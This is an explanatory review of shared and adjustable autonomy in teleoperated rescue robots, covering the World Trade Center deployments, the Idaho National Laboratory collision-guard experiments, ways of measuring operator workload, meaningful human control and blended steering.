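# Shared and adjustable autonomy in rescue robots and its effect on operators

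## How rescue robots are driven and how the driving can be shared

A rescue robot is a remotely operated machine that emergency crews send where people cannot safely go, such as a collapsed building, a burnt-out factory or a contaminated room. Many ground robots run on tracks, while others have wheels or legs. Some tracked models also have flippers, which are short powered tracks that swing up or down to help the robot climb and keep its balance. In most real emergencies, a person drives the robot from a control station, using a joystick and the images from its cameras.

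Driving this way is slow and tiring, and researchers have built many systems that hand part of it to the robot. The robot may stop itself short of a wall, correct the operator's steering, climb a staircase by itself or drive alone for a few minutes. Shared autonomy is a loose term for dividing the work between person and robot. With adjustable autonomy, the division can change during a mission. Whether sharing the driving helps the operator depends on what the robot does, which of the two can overrule the other, and what the experimenters measured.

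### What the operator does

The operator of a tracked robot steers, picks the camera that shows the most, sets the flippers for the ground ahead and, if the robot has an arm, moves its joints. A wheeled robot has no flippers to set. On a legged robot, on-board software places the feet while the operator steers the body, but a fall can end the run. While driving any of these robots, the operator also uses the same video feed to look for victims or damage, and tells colleagues what it shows.

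The search of the World Trade Center ruins in September 2001 was the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. Murphy (2004), who led one of the four robot teams, reports in *Trial by Fire* that crews took robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September, used them on four of those shifts and looked into eight voids. Most voids were less than a metre wide, so the crews mainly chose tracked robots the size of a shoebox, which moved at under 8 centimetres a second and received power and commands through a cable. The average stay in a void was 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest was under 25 minutes. On one twelve-hour shift, the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting.

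Driving the robots during those few minutes was hard work. The camera sat close to the ground and gave no sense of depth and no view to the side, so the robots often drove over something or got wedged against an obstacle just outside the picture. Office paper filled many voids, and the robots sank into it. Something blocked the camera for 18% of an average run. The small robots had no instrument to measure how far they had travelled, so the crew judged the distance by how much cable had gone into the hole. A second person handled the cable, tugging it about once a minute to keep it from tangling and, slightly more often, using it to help the robot over an obstacle.

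A later analysis of the videotapes found one collision for every four drops into the rubble. The robot spent 8.9% of the average run either stuck on top of debris or in the wrong shape for the terrain. Experienced operators spent about a tenth of their time adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera corrected its own brightness and cancelled the adjustment. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view. The most serious error was that searchers on site recognised only one of three sets of human remains that the camera passed in one void. Fire-rescue staff in Florida found the other two when they reviewed the tapes.

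The searchers saw only the torso even when they watched the footage repeatedly with nobody steering, so the burden of driving alone does not explain why they missed the other remains. Murphy attributes the failure to the limits of unaided, exhausted human perception. A robot that drove itself would have freed some of the searchers' attention, but a burnt hand would have been just as hard to tell from rubble.

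Two further studies support separating the looking from the driving. In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) studied five operators in a disaster exercise and found that they turned to teammates to make sense of what the robot showed them. She concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team. In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) drove the robot themselves in a five-day German exercise. They divided their difficulties into perceptual demands, which came from narrow, flickering camera pictures, and task demands, which came from controlling the robot manually. Each kind of demand makes the other worse. Better maps and cameras ease the perceptual demands but don't reduce the work of manual control, so Chiou and colleagues argue for letting the robot do some of the driving.

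No robot on the World Trade Center rubble in 2001 could do any of its own driving, because the two types used there had no connection for computer control. An earlier prototype had software that let it right itself after a fall, but this did not carry over to the successor model. Murphy thought full autonomy was unrealistic in such terrain and unwelcome to rescuers, who did not trust it, and recommended partial help for tired operators instead.

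Since then, the obstacles to sharing the driving have changed more than the practice has. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to open a valve beside a reactor full of explosive gas after a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024. The team had a box of sensors and assistance software ready for their robot, but they removed it because it had no protection against corrosive air or firefighting water and needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up in time across the 200-metre safety distance. They drove the robot by hand, using three camera pictures.

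### One doorway, seven ways to cross it

The German exercise used teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot directly from a distance with no help from the robot. The operator drove a Telemax, a tracked robot with flippers and an arm, up to a closed door and hooked the handle with a loop of steel wire. The operator then had to work the arm and reverse the whole robot at the same time to give the door room to swing. To cross a steep ramp at the sill, the operator extended the flippers, then folded them again inside. The mission, which also involved putting a battery-sized "radioactive" object into a container, took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed a spotter nearby to talk them through getting the robot out again.

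Guarded teleoperation, also called safeguarded teleoperation or safe mode, leaves the steering to the operator but lets the robot slow or stop itself to avoid a collision. If the operator approaches the doorway too far to the left, the robot uses a rule about stopping distance to halt before its track hits the frame. The operator then has to back up and find a better line. Doorways are difficult for such a guard because a generous safety margin can stop the robot in front of a gap it would fit through, and a door it must push open looks much like a wall. The guard also depends on its sensors. In the World Trade Center voids, there were obstacles above and below the robot as well as to its sides, and Murphy doubted that a laser scanning a single plane would have been much use.

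Blending is a form of shared control, in which the person and the robot shape the same movement at the same time. When the operator pushes the joystick forward and a little left to go through a doorway, the robot calculates a heading through the middle, and the motors receive a weighted mix of the two commands. A small weight on the robot's command adjusts the operator's steering slightly, while a large one leaves the operator with little influence. The robot usually gets through the doorway more neatly than it would with the operator steering alone. But the operator may have wanted to keep left to look behind the door, in which case the robot's correction interferes with that plan.

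A semi-autonomous behaviour gives the robot one bounded task. For example, the operator lines the robot up with the sill and presses a button, and the robot sets its flippers, climbs the ramp, folds the flippers and returns control. The robot does more on its own during the climb than it would under blending, but the operator does all the driving for the rest of the mission.

In waypoint driving, the operator marks a point on a map, in this case somewhere in the room beyond the door, and the robot plans a route and drives it. The robot needs a map and must keep track of its position on it. The door must also be open, because a closed one appears on the map as part of the wall. At the chemical plant, the crew knew beforehand where the reactor stood, and Lichtenfeld and colleagues think waypoint driving would have been particularly useful there. Instead, the operator drove the short approach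 manually, which took ten minutes, while a member of the plant's crisis team identified the reactor in the camera images.

Directed autonomy leaves more of the decisions to the robots. The operator tells one or several robots to search and marks part of the building as urgent, and the robots choose their own routes, including which doors to try. The operator may never look at a given door unless something goes wrong there. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a comparison across 16 search missions, operators sometimes went back to driving by hand when something went wrong. One operator said they stepped in because a legged robot had gone down, another robot was making slow progress, and time was running out.

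Under full autonomy, the robot finds the doorway, crosses it or gives up, and searches the room without human intervention, even if it gets stuck on the sill. Operators who watched fully autonomous runs in the same comparison could name moments when they would have acted differently. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) found that rescue robots in practice were either teleoperated or semi-autonomous, and that even autonomous search of a bounded area existed only in experimental systems.

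### How much the robot does, and who may change it

The seven designs differ in their level of autonomy, meaning how much of the driving the robot controls at a given moment, but they don't specify who may change that level. Suppose the robot is driving itself to a waypoint and stalls on the ramp. If the level is fixed, the operator can only send another waypoint. Under human-initiative control, the operator can take over with the joystick, and only the operator may switch levels. Under mixed-initiative control, the robot's software may also switch levels, so it may take over if the operator spins the tracks on the ramp for a while. Human-initiative and mixed-initiative control are both kinds of adjustable autonomy. In mixed-initiative systems, the operator and the robot can end up repeatedly overriding each other, which researchers call conflict for control.

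A robot can intervene without changing the level of autonomy, which is partly why people confuse the two. When a guarding function stops the robot at a door frame, the robot has acted on its own, but the operator is driving both before and after. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) treat guarding and blending as initiative within a single level, and use "switching" only for a change in who drives.

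Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, draw a useful distinction between systems that share control and systems that change the level of autonomy. They reserve "adjustable autonomy" for changes that only humans make and "sliding autonomy" for changes that only the machine makes. Chiou and colleagues use adjustable, sliding, shared and variable autonomy as names for the same thing. In the broad sense, adjustable autonomy covers every design whose level can change during a mission, whether a human or the machine changes it, so readers have to check which one did in each experiment.

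Two robots with the same score for level of autonomy can differ in ways that matter to the operator. Both may be driving to a waypoint with identical software and identical paths, but one operator can take the joystick at any instant, while the other has to work through a menu or finds that the robot takes the driving back a few seconds later. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on people working with AI, found that more autonomy is not uniformly good or bad. The outcome depended on how people and machines shared control, how smoothly responsibility passed between them and whether the person could keep track of what was going on.

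### What the experiments measure

The most common measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that operators fill in after a run. They rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and the ratings are combined into a score, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. The questionnaire is easy to use and records what the operator felt, which instruments on the robot cannot measure. But a single score for a whole run doesn't show which parts were hard, such as two difficult minutes at a doorway after ten easy ones. Operators who have just succeeded may also remember the run as taking less effort than it did. Contreras and colleagues found that studies of robots with arms still rely mainly on such ratings and rarely take measurements from the operator's body.

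A secondary task gets at workload from the side. The experimenter gives the operator extra work, such as arithmetic or matching rotated shapes, either to load the operator's attention or to see how much of it the driving leaves over. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, turned this into a calculation. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to its best. If the robots are alike and work independently, the largest number that one person can manage is

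N = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, its operator has time for three others like it, or four in all. A teleoperated robot fails almost as soon as the operator looks away, so its neglect time is close to zero and N, the number of robots one operator can handle, is close to one.

The measured neglect time for the same robot is longer if the experimenter sets a lower threshold for acceptable driving, and shorter if the environment is more cluttered. One operator may maintain driving performance at the expense of the arithmetic task while another does the reverse, so a secondary-task score means little without the driving score. The shape-rotation task is also only a substitute for what competes with driving in a real search, which is recognising a person under dust, the reason for sending the robot.

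Some experiments count joystick movements or button presses. These counts are objective and easy to log, but they are the most misleading of the measures when the designs being compared differ in level of autonomy. A robot that drives itself needs fewer inputs by design, and the count is the same whether the operator is relaxed or staring at the screen with a thumb over the stop button.

*Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021) compared three interfaces for a remote robot that differed clearly in how long the robot acted by itself. Operators reported lower workload on the NASA-TLX with either of the two more autonomous interfaces than with the least autonomous one. Between those two, the experiment detected no difference in reported workload (p = .49), although the robot worked alone for longer with one of them. This does not prove that the two were equally tiring, but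 it is a good reason not to infer operators' workload from the robot's share of the work.

A high count of inputs can also mislead, because not every input reflects difficult driving. Operators at the World Trade Center adjusted the headlights because they had a bad view, and tired operators in the German exercise made many movements that the task did not need.

Completion time mostly avoids such problems when the course and goal are fixed, but an operator can still finish quickly by searching carelessly, for example by not looking behind a door. Practice also shortens times, so if everyone drives by hand first and uses the new system second, the new system will look better than it is unless operators are trained beforehand or the order varies. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) investigated how training relates to performance in robots with switchable levels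 of autonomy, and described the question as previously unexplored.

Collisions matter most to the robot's owner, but they are rare enough to make testing difficult. At the World Trade Center rate of one collision in four drops, an experimenter would need a great many runs to tell a good collision guard from a useless one. Laboratory courses address this by using narrow gaps that provoke contact. Collisions are also hard to define, because a robot that nudges a door open has touched something on purpose. A collision count needs a completion time next to it, because a robot that does not move will have no collisions.

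These figures all describe the driving. In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues argued that measures for search and rescue should cover the whole work system, including how the robot affects people's own work. By that standard, the missed remains matter more than the collisions, yet few driving experiments would have recorded the missed remains.

### Four checks of meaningful control

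The measures above can all improve while the operator loses track of what the robot is doing. The operator would then lack "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue in *Let Me Take Over* that having a human present does not in itself amount to oversight. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) apply the concept of meaningful human control to robots that firefighters still mostly teleoperate. They start from two philosophical conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

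Those conditions are hard to observe in an experiment. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) brings them closer to engineering by setting out four properties: an explicit statement of the moral limits within which the system may operate, compatible representations of the situation in the human and the machine, people with both the ability and the authority to control the machine, and a link from its actions to people who are aware of their responsibility. Some of these requirements concern designers and commanders. For the person driving a robot through a doorway, control is meaningful if the operator knows who is driving and can predict the robot, redirect it and stop it in time, all of which an observer can check.

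An experimenter can test whether the operator knows if the robot is driving itself by pausing the run and asking, or by logging how often the operator pushes the joystick while it has no effect. Testing whether the operator can predict the robot's behavior is just as easy. Before the robot reaches a door, the operator says whether it will stop, turn or go through, and the experimenter compares the answer with what happens.

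Testing redirection requires a change of plan mid-run. The operator gives the robot a new goal, and the log records whether the robot switched to it, how long that took and whether it later drifted back to its old course. Operators can use their authority to redirect only if they notice the need. Verhagen and colleagues suggest scoring whether they do the way psychologists score a detection task. In their scheme, the robot passes morally sensitive decisions to the human and keeps the others. When it wrongly keeps a sensitive decision, the human scores a hit for taking it back and a miss for letting it go. The same scoring would work for noticing that a robot is about to drive off a ledge.

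The faster a robot moves, the further it travels before its operator can stop it. If a robot is moving at half a metre a second, its operator takes a second to react and the link adds half a second, it travels 75 centimetres before its brakes begin to act. The shoebox-sized robots of 2001 were slower and would travel 11 centimetres in the same time.

Even plain teleoperation can fail these checks. The one wireless robot that crews sent into the World Trade Center rubble lost its radio link seven minutes into its run, on the way back to the entry point. The operator was clearly supposed to be driving but could no longer steer it. The crew pulled on the safety rope, but it broke, and they never recovered the robot.

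## The Idaho experiments with a robot that refuses to hit obstacles

In the early 2000s, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy site, wrote control software for a robot that stops short of an obstacle even if its operator keeps pushing the joystick forward. The department inspected hazardous places with robots that were either teleoperated or fully autonomous. Operators of the teleoperated robots got a poor sense of the robot's surroundings over the radio link, while the autonomous robots encountered situations that their software could not interpret. *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue* (Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble, 2002) describes an intermediate design, in which the operator can change the robot's level of autonomy during a mission.

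The idea dates back to at least the late 1980s, when a US Navy laboratory in San Diego had a robot whose on-board computers altered the operator's speed and steering commands to keep it from hitting things (Pacis, Everett and colleagues, 2004, *Enhancing Functionality and Autonomy in Man-Portable Robots*). The Idaho engineers developed their own version and tested it on nearly 300 people with little or no experience driving robots.

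The Idaho researchers used wheeled robots made by iRobot. The one they took to a rescue-robot contest in Edmonton in 2002 had a laser rangefinder at the front, 17 sonar sensors around its middle and contact-sensing strips at both ends. Infrared sensors on top detected anything within nine inches (23 centimetres) of the cameras, and others pointed at the floor ahead to keep the robot from driving off a landing. These additional sensors partly answer Murphy's objection that a laser scanning a single plane misses obstacles above and below it.

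### Four modes on one robot

Tele mode is plain teleoperation, except that the robot stops if it loses communications. Safe mode adds the collision guard, which makes it guarded teleoperation.

In shared mode, the robot drives, steering itself around whatever its sensors detect within about six to ten metres. The operator can nudge the joystick to redirect it, and the robot follows that input briefly before it resumes driving on its own. It can also prompt the operator for directions through a text box, for example whether to go left or right when the way ahead is blocked. The operator and the robot mostly take turns steering, so shared mode is not really shared control, despite its name.

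In autonomous mode, the operator sets a task, such as patrolling or searching a region marked on the map, and the robot plans the route and does all the steering.

The operator could switch among all four modes. Tele mode was useful for pushing a door open or shoving a chair aside, since a collision guard would treat both as obstacles. Autonomous mode suited places where the radio link was intermittent. Operators could also keep some protection while pushing things by setting a limit on resistance. The robot compared the effort of its motors with its actual movement and stopped if the resistance exceeded that limit.

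At the Edmonton contest, the team had its most successful runs mainly in shared mode. The mapping software was not yet working with the rest of the system, and the operator had trouble remembering where the robot was. The contest did not compare the modes under controlled conditions, so the team's preference for shared mode still had to be tested in experiments.

### How the guard chooses a speed

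A simple collision guard uses the robot's speed to calculate a safe distance, and brakes when something comes closer than that. The robot's stopping point depends on its weight, its motors and how fast it was going. An operator who sees it stop half a metre from one wall and ten centimetres from the next may conclude that something is wrong with it.

The Idaho guard aims to stop the robot at the same distance every time, about two inches (5 centimetres) from the obstacle. Bruemmer (2010), in *Robotic guarded motion system and method*, a patent filed in 2006, sets out the procedure. The software runs through these steps again and again, perhaps hundreds of times a second, and checks the front, back, left and right of the robot:

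1. If a contact sensor shows that the robot has bumped into something, the robot backs away at a fifth of its top speed.
2. If the motors are pushing but the robot is not responding as it should, it stops moving in that direction. It has probably met something that the range sensors missed.
3. Otherwise, the software measures the distance to nearby obstacles and compares it with an "event horizon", a distance that grows with the robot's speed. An obstacle inside the event horizon is one the robot might hit if it carried on as it was.
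4. If there is an obstacle inside the event horizon, the software cuts the robot's speed by a fraction. A slower robot has a shorter event horizon, so by the next pass the obstacle may be outside it again and the robot need not slow further.
5. If an obstacle has come within a fixed "danger zone", the robot stops moving in that direction.

The guard reduces the robot's speed in small, frequent steps, so the robot stops smoothly. If the operator drives alongside a wall rather than towards it, the guard may slow the robot but does not stop it, which makes narrow passages easier to get through.

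The published account of the experiments, Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, describes the event horizon as the greatest speed from which the robot can still stop in time, but gives no formula. The textbook equation for braking can serve as an illustration. A robot that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a covers a distance of v²/2a before it stops. If an obstacle is at distance d and the robot must stop at a gap s in front of it, the highest safe speed is

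v = √(2a(d − s))

Suppose the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and must leave a gap of 5 centimetres.

| Distance to obstacle | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1.05 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.09 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0 |

An operator who holds the joystick fully forward would notice the robot slowing from about a metre away, but one who asks for only 0.3 metres a second would not notice the guard until the obstacle was 14 centimetres away. The calculation also runs on the robot, so the robot can brake without waiting for the operator to react or for a command to arrive by radio. At half a metre a second, the teleoperated robot in the earlier example travelled 75 centimetres during those delays, while the guarded robot starts to brake 30 centimetres from the wall and still stops in time.

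The real guard would slow the robot somewhat differently. In Bruemmer's patent, the event horizon grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. A proportional rule halves the permitted speed whenever the remaining gap halves, so the robot would finish its approach more gently than the table suggests.

A guard can protect the robot only from what its sensors detect in time. In the patent's example, a person or another robot moves suddenly into the way, leaving no time for a gradual slowdown. Sensors can also fail, and Pacis and colleagues describe how the robot may keep its speed down if its laser data become invalid and it has only sonar. They also report that the constant stopping distance made operators trust the robot more. That is plausible, but none of the three experiments published in 2005 compared a constant stopping distance with a varying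 one.

### Why a guarded robot can look broken

When the guard overrides a command, the operator at first notices only that the joystick has stopped working. The Idaho engineers therefore added signs to the screen to explain the refusal. Red ovals appeared beside the wheels of a small picture of the robot to mark blocked directions. When an object was close to the left wheels, for example, the ovals showed that the robot could not turn.

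Operators sometimes overlooked the ovals, so the engineers added a joystick with force feedback. It resisted when the operator pushed it in a blocked direction and vibrated if the operator kept pushing. Operators could therefore feel that the way was blocked even while watching the video.

Doorways remained difficult because the camera picture contradicted the warning. As the robot approaches a doorway, the frame leaves the picture well before the robot reaches it. With a 50-degree field of view, both sides of a 90-centimetre doorway disappear when the camera is still almost a metre away. The operator then sees only the next room and may believe that the robot is already in it. If the robot is slightly off-centre, the guard stops it before it hits the frame. The screen shows a warning of an obstacle in front, but the video shows open floor, so the obvious conclusion is that the robot or its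 sensors have failed.

An operator who reaches that conclusion may keep pushing forward, or switch the guard off and drive into the frame. Better video might not help, because the obstacle is outside the picture. Bruemmer and colleagues suspected that the video gave operators a false sense of knowing where they were, and built a three-dimensional map to correct it. The robot made a flat map with its laser, and the software raised the walls into solid shapes. Operators could look at the scene from the robot's position or from above, where they could still see the door frame beside the robot. The map used the same information as the robot's decisions, so operators could also see what the robot was reacting to.

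### The struggle over getting unstuck

Shared mode originally included a routine called "get unstuck", which started automatically when obstacles hemmed the robot in. The robot would back out, or turn until the way ahead was clear. The engineers wrote the routine for cluttered spots that a distant operator would find hard to escape.

Some people in an early usability test said the robot's behavior in shared mode confused them, although most felt they had a high level of control. The researchers reviewed the video recordings and found that when "get unstuck" started automatically, it could lead to a fight for control. For example, an operator trying to squeeze forward through a gap might find the robot reversing and push the joystick harder to correct it. The robot would give way, get hemmed in again and start reversing again. Both would be working to free the robot, but without information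 about each other's planned movements.

The engineers changed the software so that the robot asks for permission before it starts the routine. This way, the operator knows that the robot is stuck and what it proposes to do, and can decide who drives next. The operator might refuse, for example, because the apparent dead end is a curtain the robot could push through. But if the operator is busy or the radio link is down, the robot stays stuck while it waits for an answer.

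Bruemmer and colleagues describe the change as a response to what they saw on the recordings. They did not compare the old and new versions, so they cannot say how much confusion the question removed. But the episode shows that the operator and robot can conflict over control when the robot begins a manoeuvre unannounced while the operator is in the middle of another. On-screen text had not been enough to prevent this. Marble, Bruemmer and Few (2003) report in *Lessons learned from usability tests with a collaborative cognitive workspace* that in the early test, the robot's initiative sometimes confused people who had received only a brief introduction to the system, even though the interface displayed written explanations.

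### Sixty seconds to find five objects

The first of the three experiments in the 2005 paper took place at the laboratory's annual science exposition. The 107 volunteers were between 3 and 78 years old, with an average age of 14, and none had driven a robot remotely before. They drove from another location, without practice, and each had 60 seconds to find as many of five objects as possible: two mannequins, a stuffed dog, a disabled robot and a fake explosive device. Office dividers and pylons stood in the way, and some objects were visible only from certain positions.

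The researchers assigned volunteers alternately to safe mode and shared mode. Those in shared mode found 2.87 objects on average, compared with 2.35 in safe mode, a statistically significant difference. Age and sex had no detectable effect.

Bruemmer and colleagues took this as evidence that the robot could navigate better than a human operator. But every volunteer also had a camera to pan, tilt and zoom. Those in shared mode could leave the driving to the robot and use the camera to search, so they may have found more because they searched better, even if the robot drove no better than they would have. *I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, leans towards this explanation. It reports that operators performed best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

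The short trial also favoured shared mode. Volunteers in safe mode had to spend part of the scored minute learning how the joystick worked, how quickly the robot turned and how much room it needed, whereas the robot in shared mode needed no practice. The experiment is good evidence that an untrained person can be useful sooner with a robot that drives itself, but it is much weaker evidence about a trained operator twenty minutes into a search.

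### Driving by map instead of video

The team ran the second experiment at the St. Louis Science Center with 64 visitors, mostly high school students. The robot was in a maze of plywood and artificial rocks and trees, several floors below the controls. Each person had three minutes to drive the robot and map as much of the maze as possible. Everyone used safe mode and could see the flat map. Half also had live video, and the other half had the three-dimensional map instead.

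The two groups explored similar amounts of the maze. The joystick vibrated when an operator kept pushing towards an obstacle that the robot had refused to approach, and the researchers counted each vibration as a navigational error. People with the three-dimensional map made 11.0 errors on average, compared with 14.3 for people with video. They also moved the joystick less, sending 1,058 messages compared with 1,229.

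This is the best controlled of the three comparisons. Both groups did all their own steering with the same guard, so neither group's joystick count was lower simply because the robot was driving, which is the usual problem with counting inputs. The researchers also sent the video most of the way over the building's wired network, so the map was not being compared with poor video. The result supports their explanation of the doorway problem, that people who could see what the robot's sensors had detected were less likely to keep trying to drive where it refused to go.

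The whole interface with the three-dimensional map also used far less radio capacity, at 64,000 bits per second compared with 3 million for the video alone. That difference could determine whether an operator can steer a robot at all when it is under concrete or in a reactor building.

But exploring a maze to make a map favours people who are looking at a map. The map is less useful in a search for victims, because a laser map with raised walls cannot distinguish a person's arm from a pipe. Bruemmer and colleagues recognised this and expected the best interface to combine a map for driving with video for searching.

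They also asked people to rate how much control they felt they had, from 1 to 10. The averages were nearly the same, 7.2 with the three-dimensional map and 7.1 with video. The paper describes this rating only for the second experiment, in which everyone used safe mode. Comparing ratings between safe and shared mode would have been more informative, because the earlier fight for control occurred in shared mode.

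### Six people and one robot

The third experiment compared safe and shared mode again. Shared mode might have done better in the first experiment only because one person had too much to do, so the researchers divided the work among six people. Two operated the camera, two drove and two navigated. The drivers had the three-dimensional map but no video. The navigators had the robot's flat map and a paper plan showing the locations of three mannequins. The people at each station could talk to the others but could not see their screens. The team had to get all three mannequins in view as quickly as possible.

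Twenty teams took part, with 120 people in total, nearly all of them school pupils. Teams in shared mode took 467 seconds on average, 27% less than the 641 seconds for teams in safe mode. Drivers in shared mode also moved the joystick less. This result answers part of the doubt about the first experiment, because other people handled the camera and the robot still got around the maze faster than these drivers could when driving was their only job. However, the drivers were untrained and couldn't see the camera picture, and there were only about ten teams in each mode.

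Teams averaged 25.1 errors in safe mode and 16.8 in shared mode, mostly because they finished sooner in shared mode. Dividing the average errors by the average times gives 2.3 errors a minute in safe mode and 2.2 in shared mode. Bruemmer and colleagues also found that errors rose with the length of the run in both modes. A shorter run with fewer errors is still worth having, but these figures don't show that people in shared mode understood the robot much better from one minute to the next.

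The joystick counts are also hard to interpret because the robot did most of the driving in shared mode. The researchers still used joystick movement as their measure of workload, and did not use a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX or a secondary task in these experiments.

The researchers listened to the teams and found that drivers sometimes refused to turn when their own navigators told them to, because they thought it better to let the robot choose. At other times drivers overrode the robot, or ignored the navigators and the camera crew. The navigators had a plan of the mannequins' locations, which the driver could not see, so a driver who preferred the robot's choice may have been giving up better information. The researchers recorded these incidents as anecdotes and did not count them, but the incidents suggest that trust in the robot can affect which teammates people listen to.

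### The missing comparison with plain teleoperation

All three experiments used the guard in every condition. The first and third compared a guarded robot with one that also drove itself, and the second compared two displays on a guarded robot. Because nobody drove in tele mode, the experiments cannot show whether the guard reduced collisions, saved time or made driving less tiring.

The joystick vibrated 25 times in an average safe-mode run, but that count may overstate how many collisions safe mode prevented. One attempt to push past an obstacle can produce several vibrations. People also drive differently when they know that the robot will protect itself, and an operator without the guard might have slowed down and kept further from the walls. The designers expected this change in driving, and in their account of the Edmonton robot Bruemmer and colleagues promote safe mode as a way to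 give commands with impunity.

A guard can also slow the work by stopping the robot needlessly at narrow gaps and confusing the operator. To weigh this lost time against the collisions prevented, an experiment would need a group driving the same course in tele mode, and a record of collisions, completion times and unnecessary stops. The course would also need some obstacles that the robot is supposed to push, because a guard performs best where the robot should never touch anything.

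The experiments also kept each person in a single mode, so they did not test whether people choose the right mode at the right time. The Idaho robot's main selling point was that operators could change modes as conditions changed.

### Practised drivers and emergency experts

The 2003 usability test gives reason to doubt that the results would carry over to professional crews. Marble and colleagues asked people to search a building for three targets with a robot that had several levels of autonomy, and nearly everyone completed the search. Newcomers to teleoperation were more willing to use the autonomous functions than skilled teleoperators, who preferred to drive directly and were more efficient when they did.

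One explanation is that practised drivers had learned to do the robot's share of the work better than it could. Another is that they had only a brief introduction to an unfamiliar form of help, and would have come to prefer it with training. The software, including the "get unstuck" routine, also changed between this test and the later experiments. The 2005 results do not show which explanation is correct, because the researchers deliberately recruited novices.

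In *I Want What You've Got* (2005), Marble, Few and Bruemmer justify testing with novices by arguing that they are more likely to expose faults in an interface, and that results from them apply to many uses, from mine clearance to radiation surveys. They also expected robots to change these jobs so much that existing experts' habits would be a poor guide. Yet their guidelines in the same paper call for tests with people similar to the eventual users, who for a rescue robot are rescuers.

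According to Bruemmer and colleagues, *Where am I?* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) tested the Idaho technology with experts from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the US government's disaster-response body. The operators spent an average of 30% of their time solely on working out where the robot was and what was around it. They knew less about the space behind the robot than about the space in front or to the sides, and they did not use the automatically generated maps for this purpose.

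This is compatible with the St. Louis experiment, in which the three-dimensional map reduced errors, because the students there had no video when they had that map, and their task was to explore. A rescuer looking for people has good reason to keep watching the video. A map doesn't help a rescuer who never looks at it, so putting the guard's information on a separate part of the screen may not be enough. The force-feedback joystick has an advantage because operators feel it wherever they are looking.

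Yanco and Drury also found that operators had difficulty keeping track of the robot's situation in autonomous mode. This seriously qualifies the gains measured in Idaho and St. Louis. The robot may drive faster when the operator does less, but an operator who has lost track of where it is will struggle to predict its next move or notice that it needs a new direction. Marble, Bruemmer and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of supervisory vs. peer-peer interaction with human-robot teams*, had themselves named trust and the ability to predict the robot as the most important requirements for working with it as a teammate.

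The Idaho team later made its software independent of any particular robot. By 2005, Marble and colleagues had transferred it to robots owned by the US Army, the Navy and other research institutions. They proposed an experiment in which several robots would run the same behaviours, so that researchers could tell a good interface from one that merely compensated for bad driving software. Bruemmer's patent later described five modes instead of four. In the new mode, between shared and autonomous, the operator gives high-level tasks, such as searching an area, and the robot plans its own route.

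Pierce, Baran and Bodt (2010) report in *Experimental evaluation of assistive behaviors for man-portable robots* that the robots US soldiers had used in the field up to 2010 were still teleoperated. They thought obstacle detection and avoidance could reach soldiers as separate functions, well before full autonomy was ready.

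## Mixing the operator's and the robot's steering to avoid obstacles

The Idaho guard could refuse a command, but it left the operator to find a better one. With blending, the robot contributes to the steering, and the motors receive a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − α) · u_operator + α · u_robot

Here u is a movement command, such as a speed and a direction, and α is the robot's share of it. At α = 0 the operator drives alone, and at α = 1 the robot does.

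### Letting the weight depend on the situation

The simplest choice is to keep the weight α fixed. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) instead use a rule that changes α with the situation. The rule might depend on the distance to the goal or to the nearest object, or on a switch that the operator flips. They propose that the robot's share should depend on how well it has predicted what the operator is trying to do.

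That still leaves a choice between timid and aggressive help. A timid rule raises α as the robot becomes more confident but never gives it full control, while an aggressive rule gives it full control as soon as its confidence passes a low threshold. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two with eight students, who moved a robot's arm by moving their own. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects. In some trials the robot helped them towards it, and in others it moved towards whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

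When the robot predicted correctly and the grasp was difficult, every student finished faster with aggressive help. When it predicted wrongly, students did better with timid help, because they could still pull the arm back. Trials averaged about 28 seconds, and aggressive help took 19 seconds longer than timid help overall. That overall figure is weak evidence about which rule is better, because the robot was wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a product. The trials are more useful for showing that how much a wrong prediction hurts performance depends heavily on α.

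Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is. An expert and a novice would then get different amounts of help at the same doorway.

### When two safe turns cancel out

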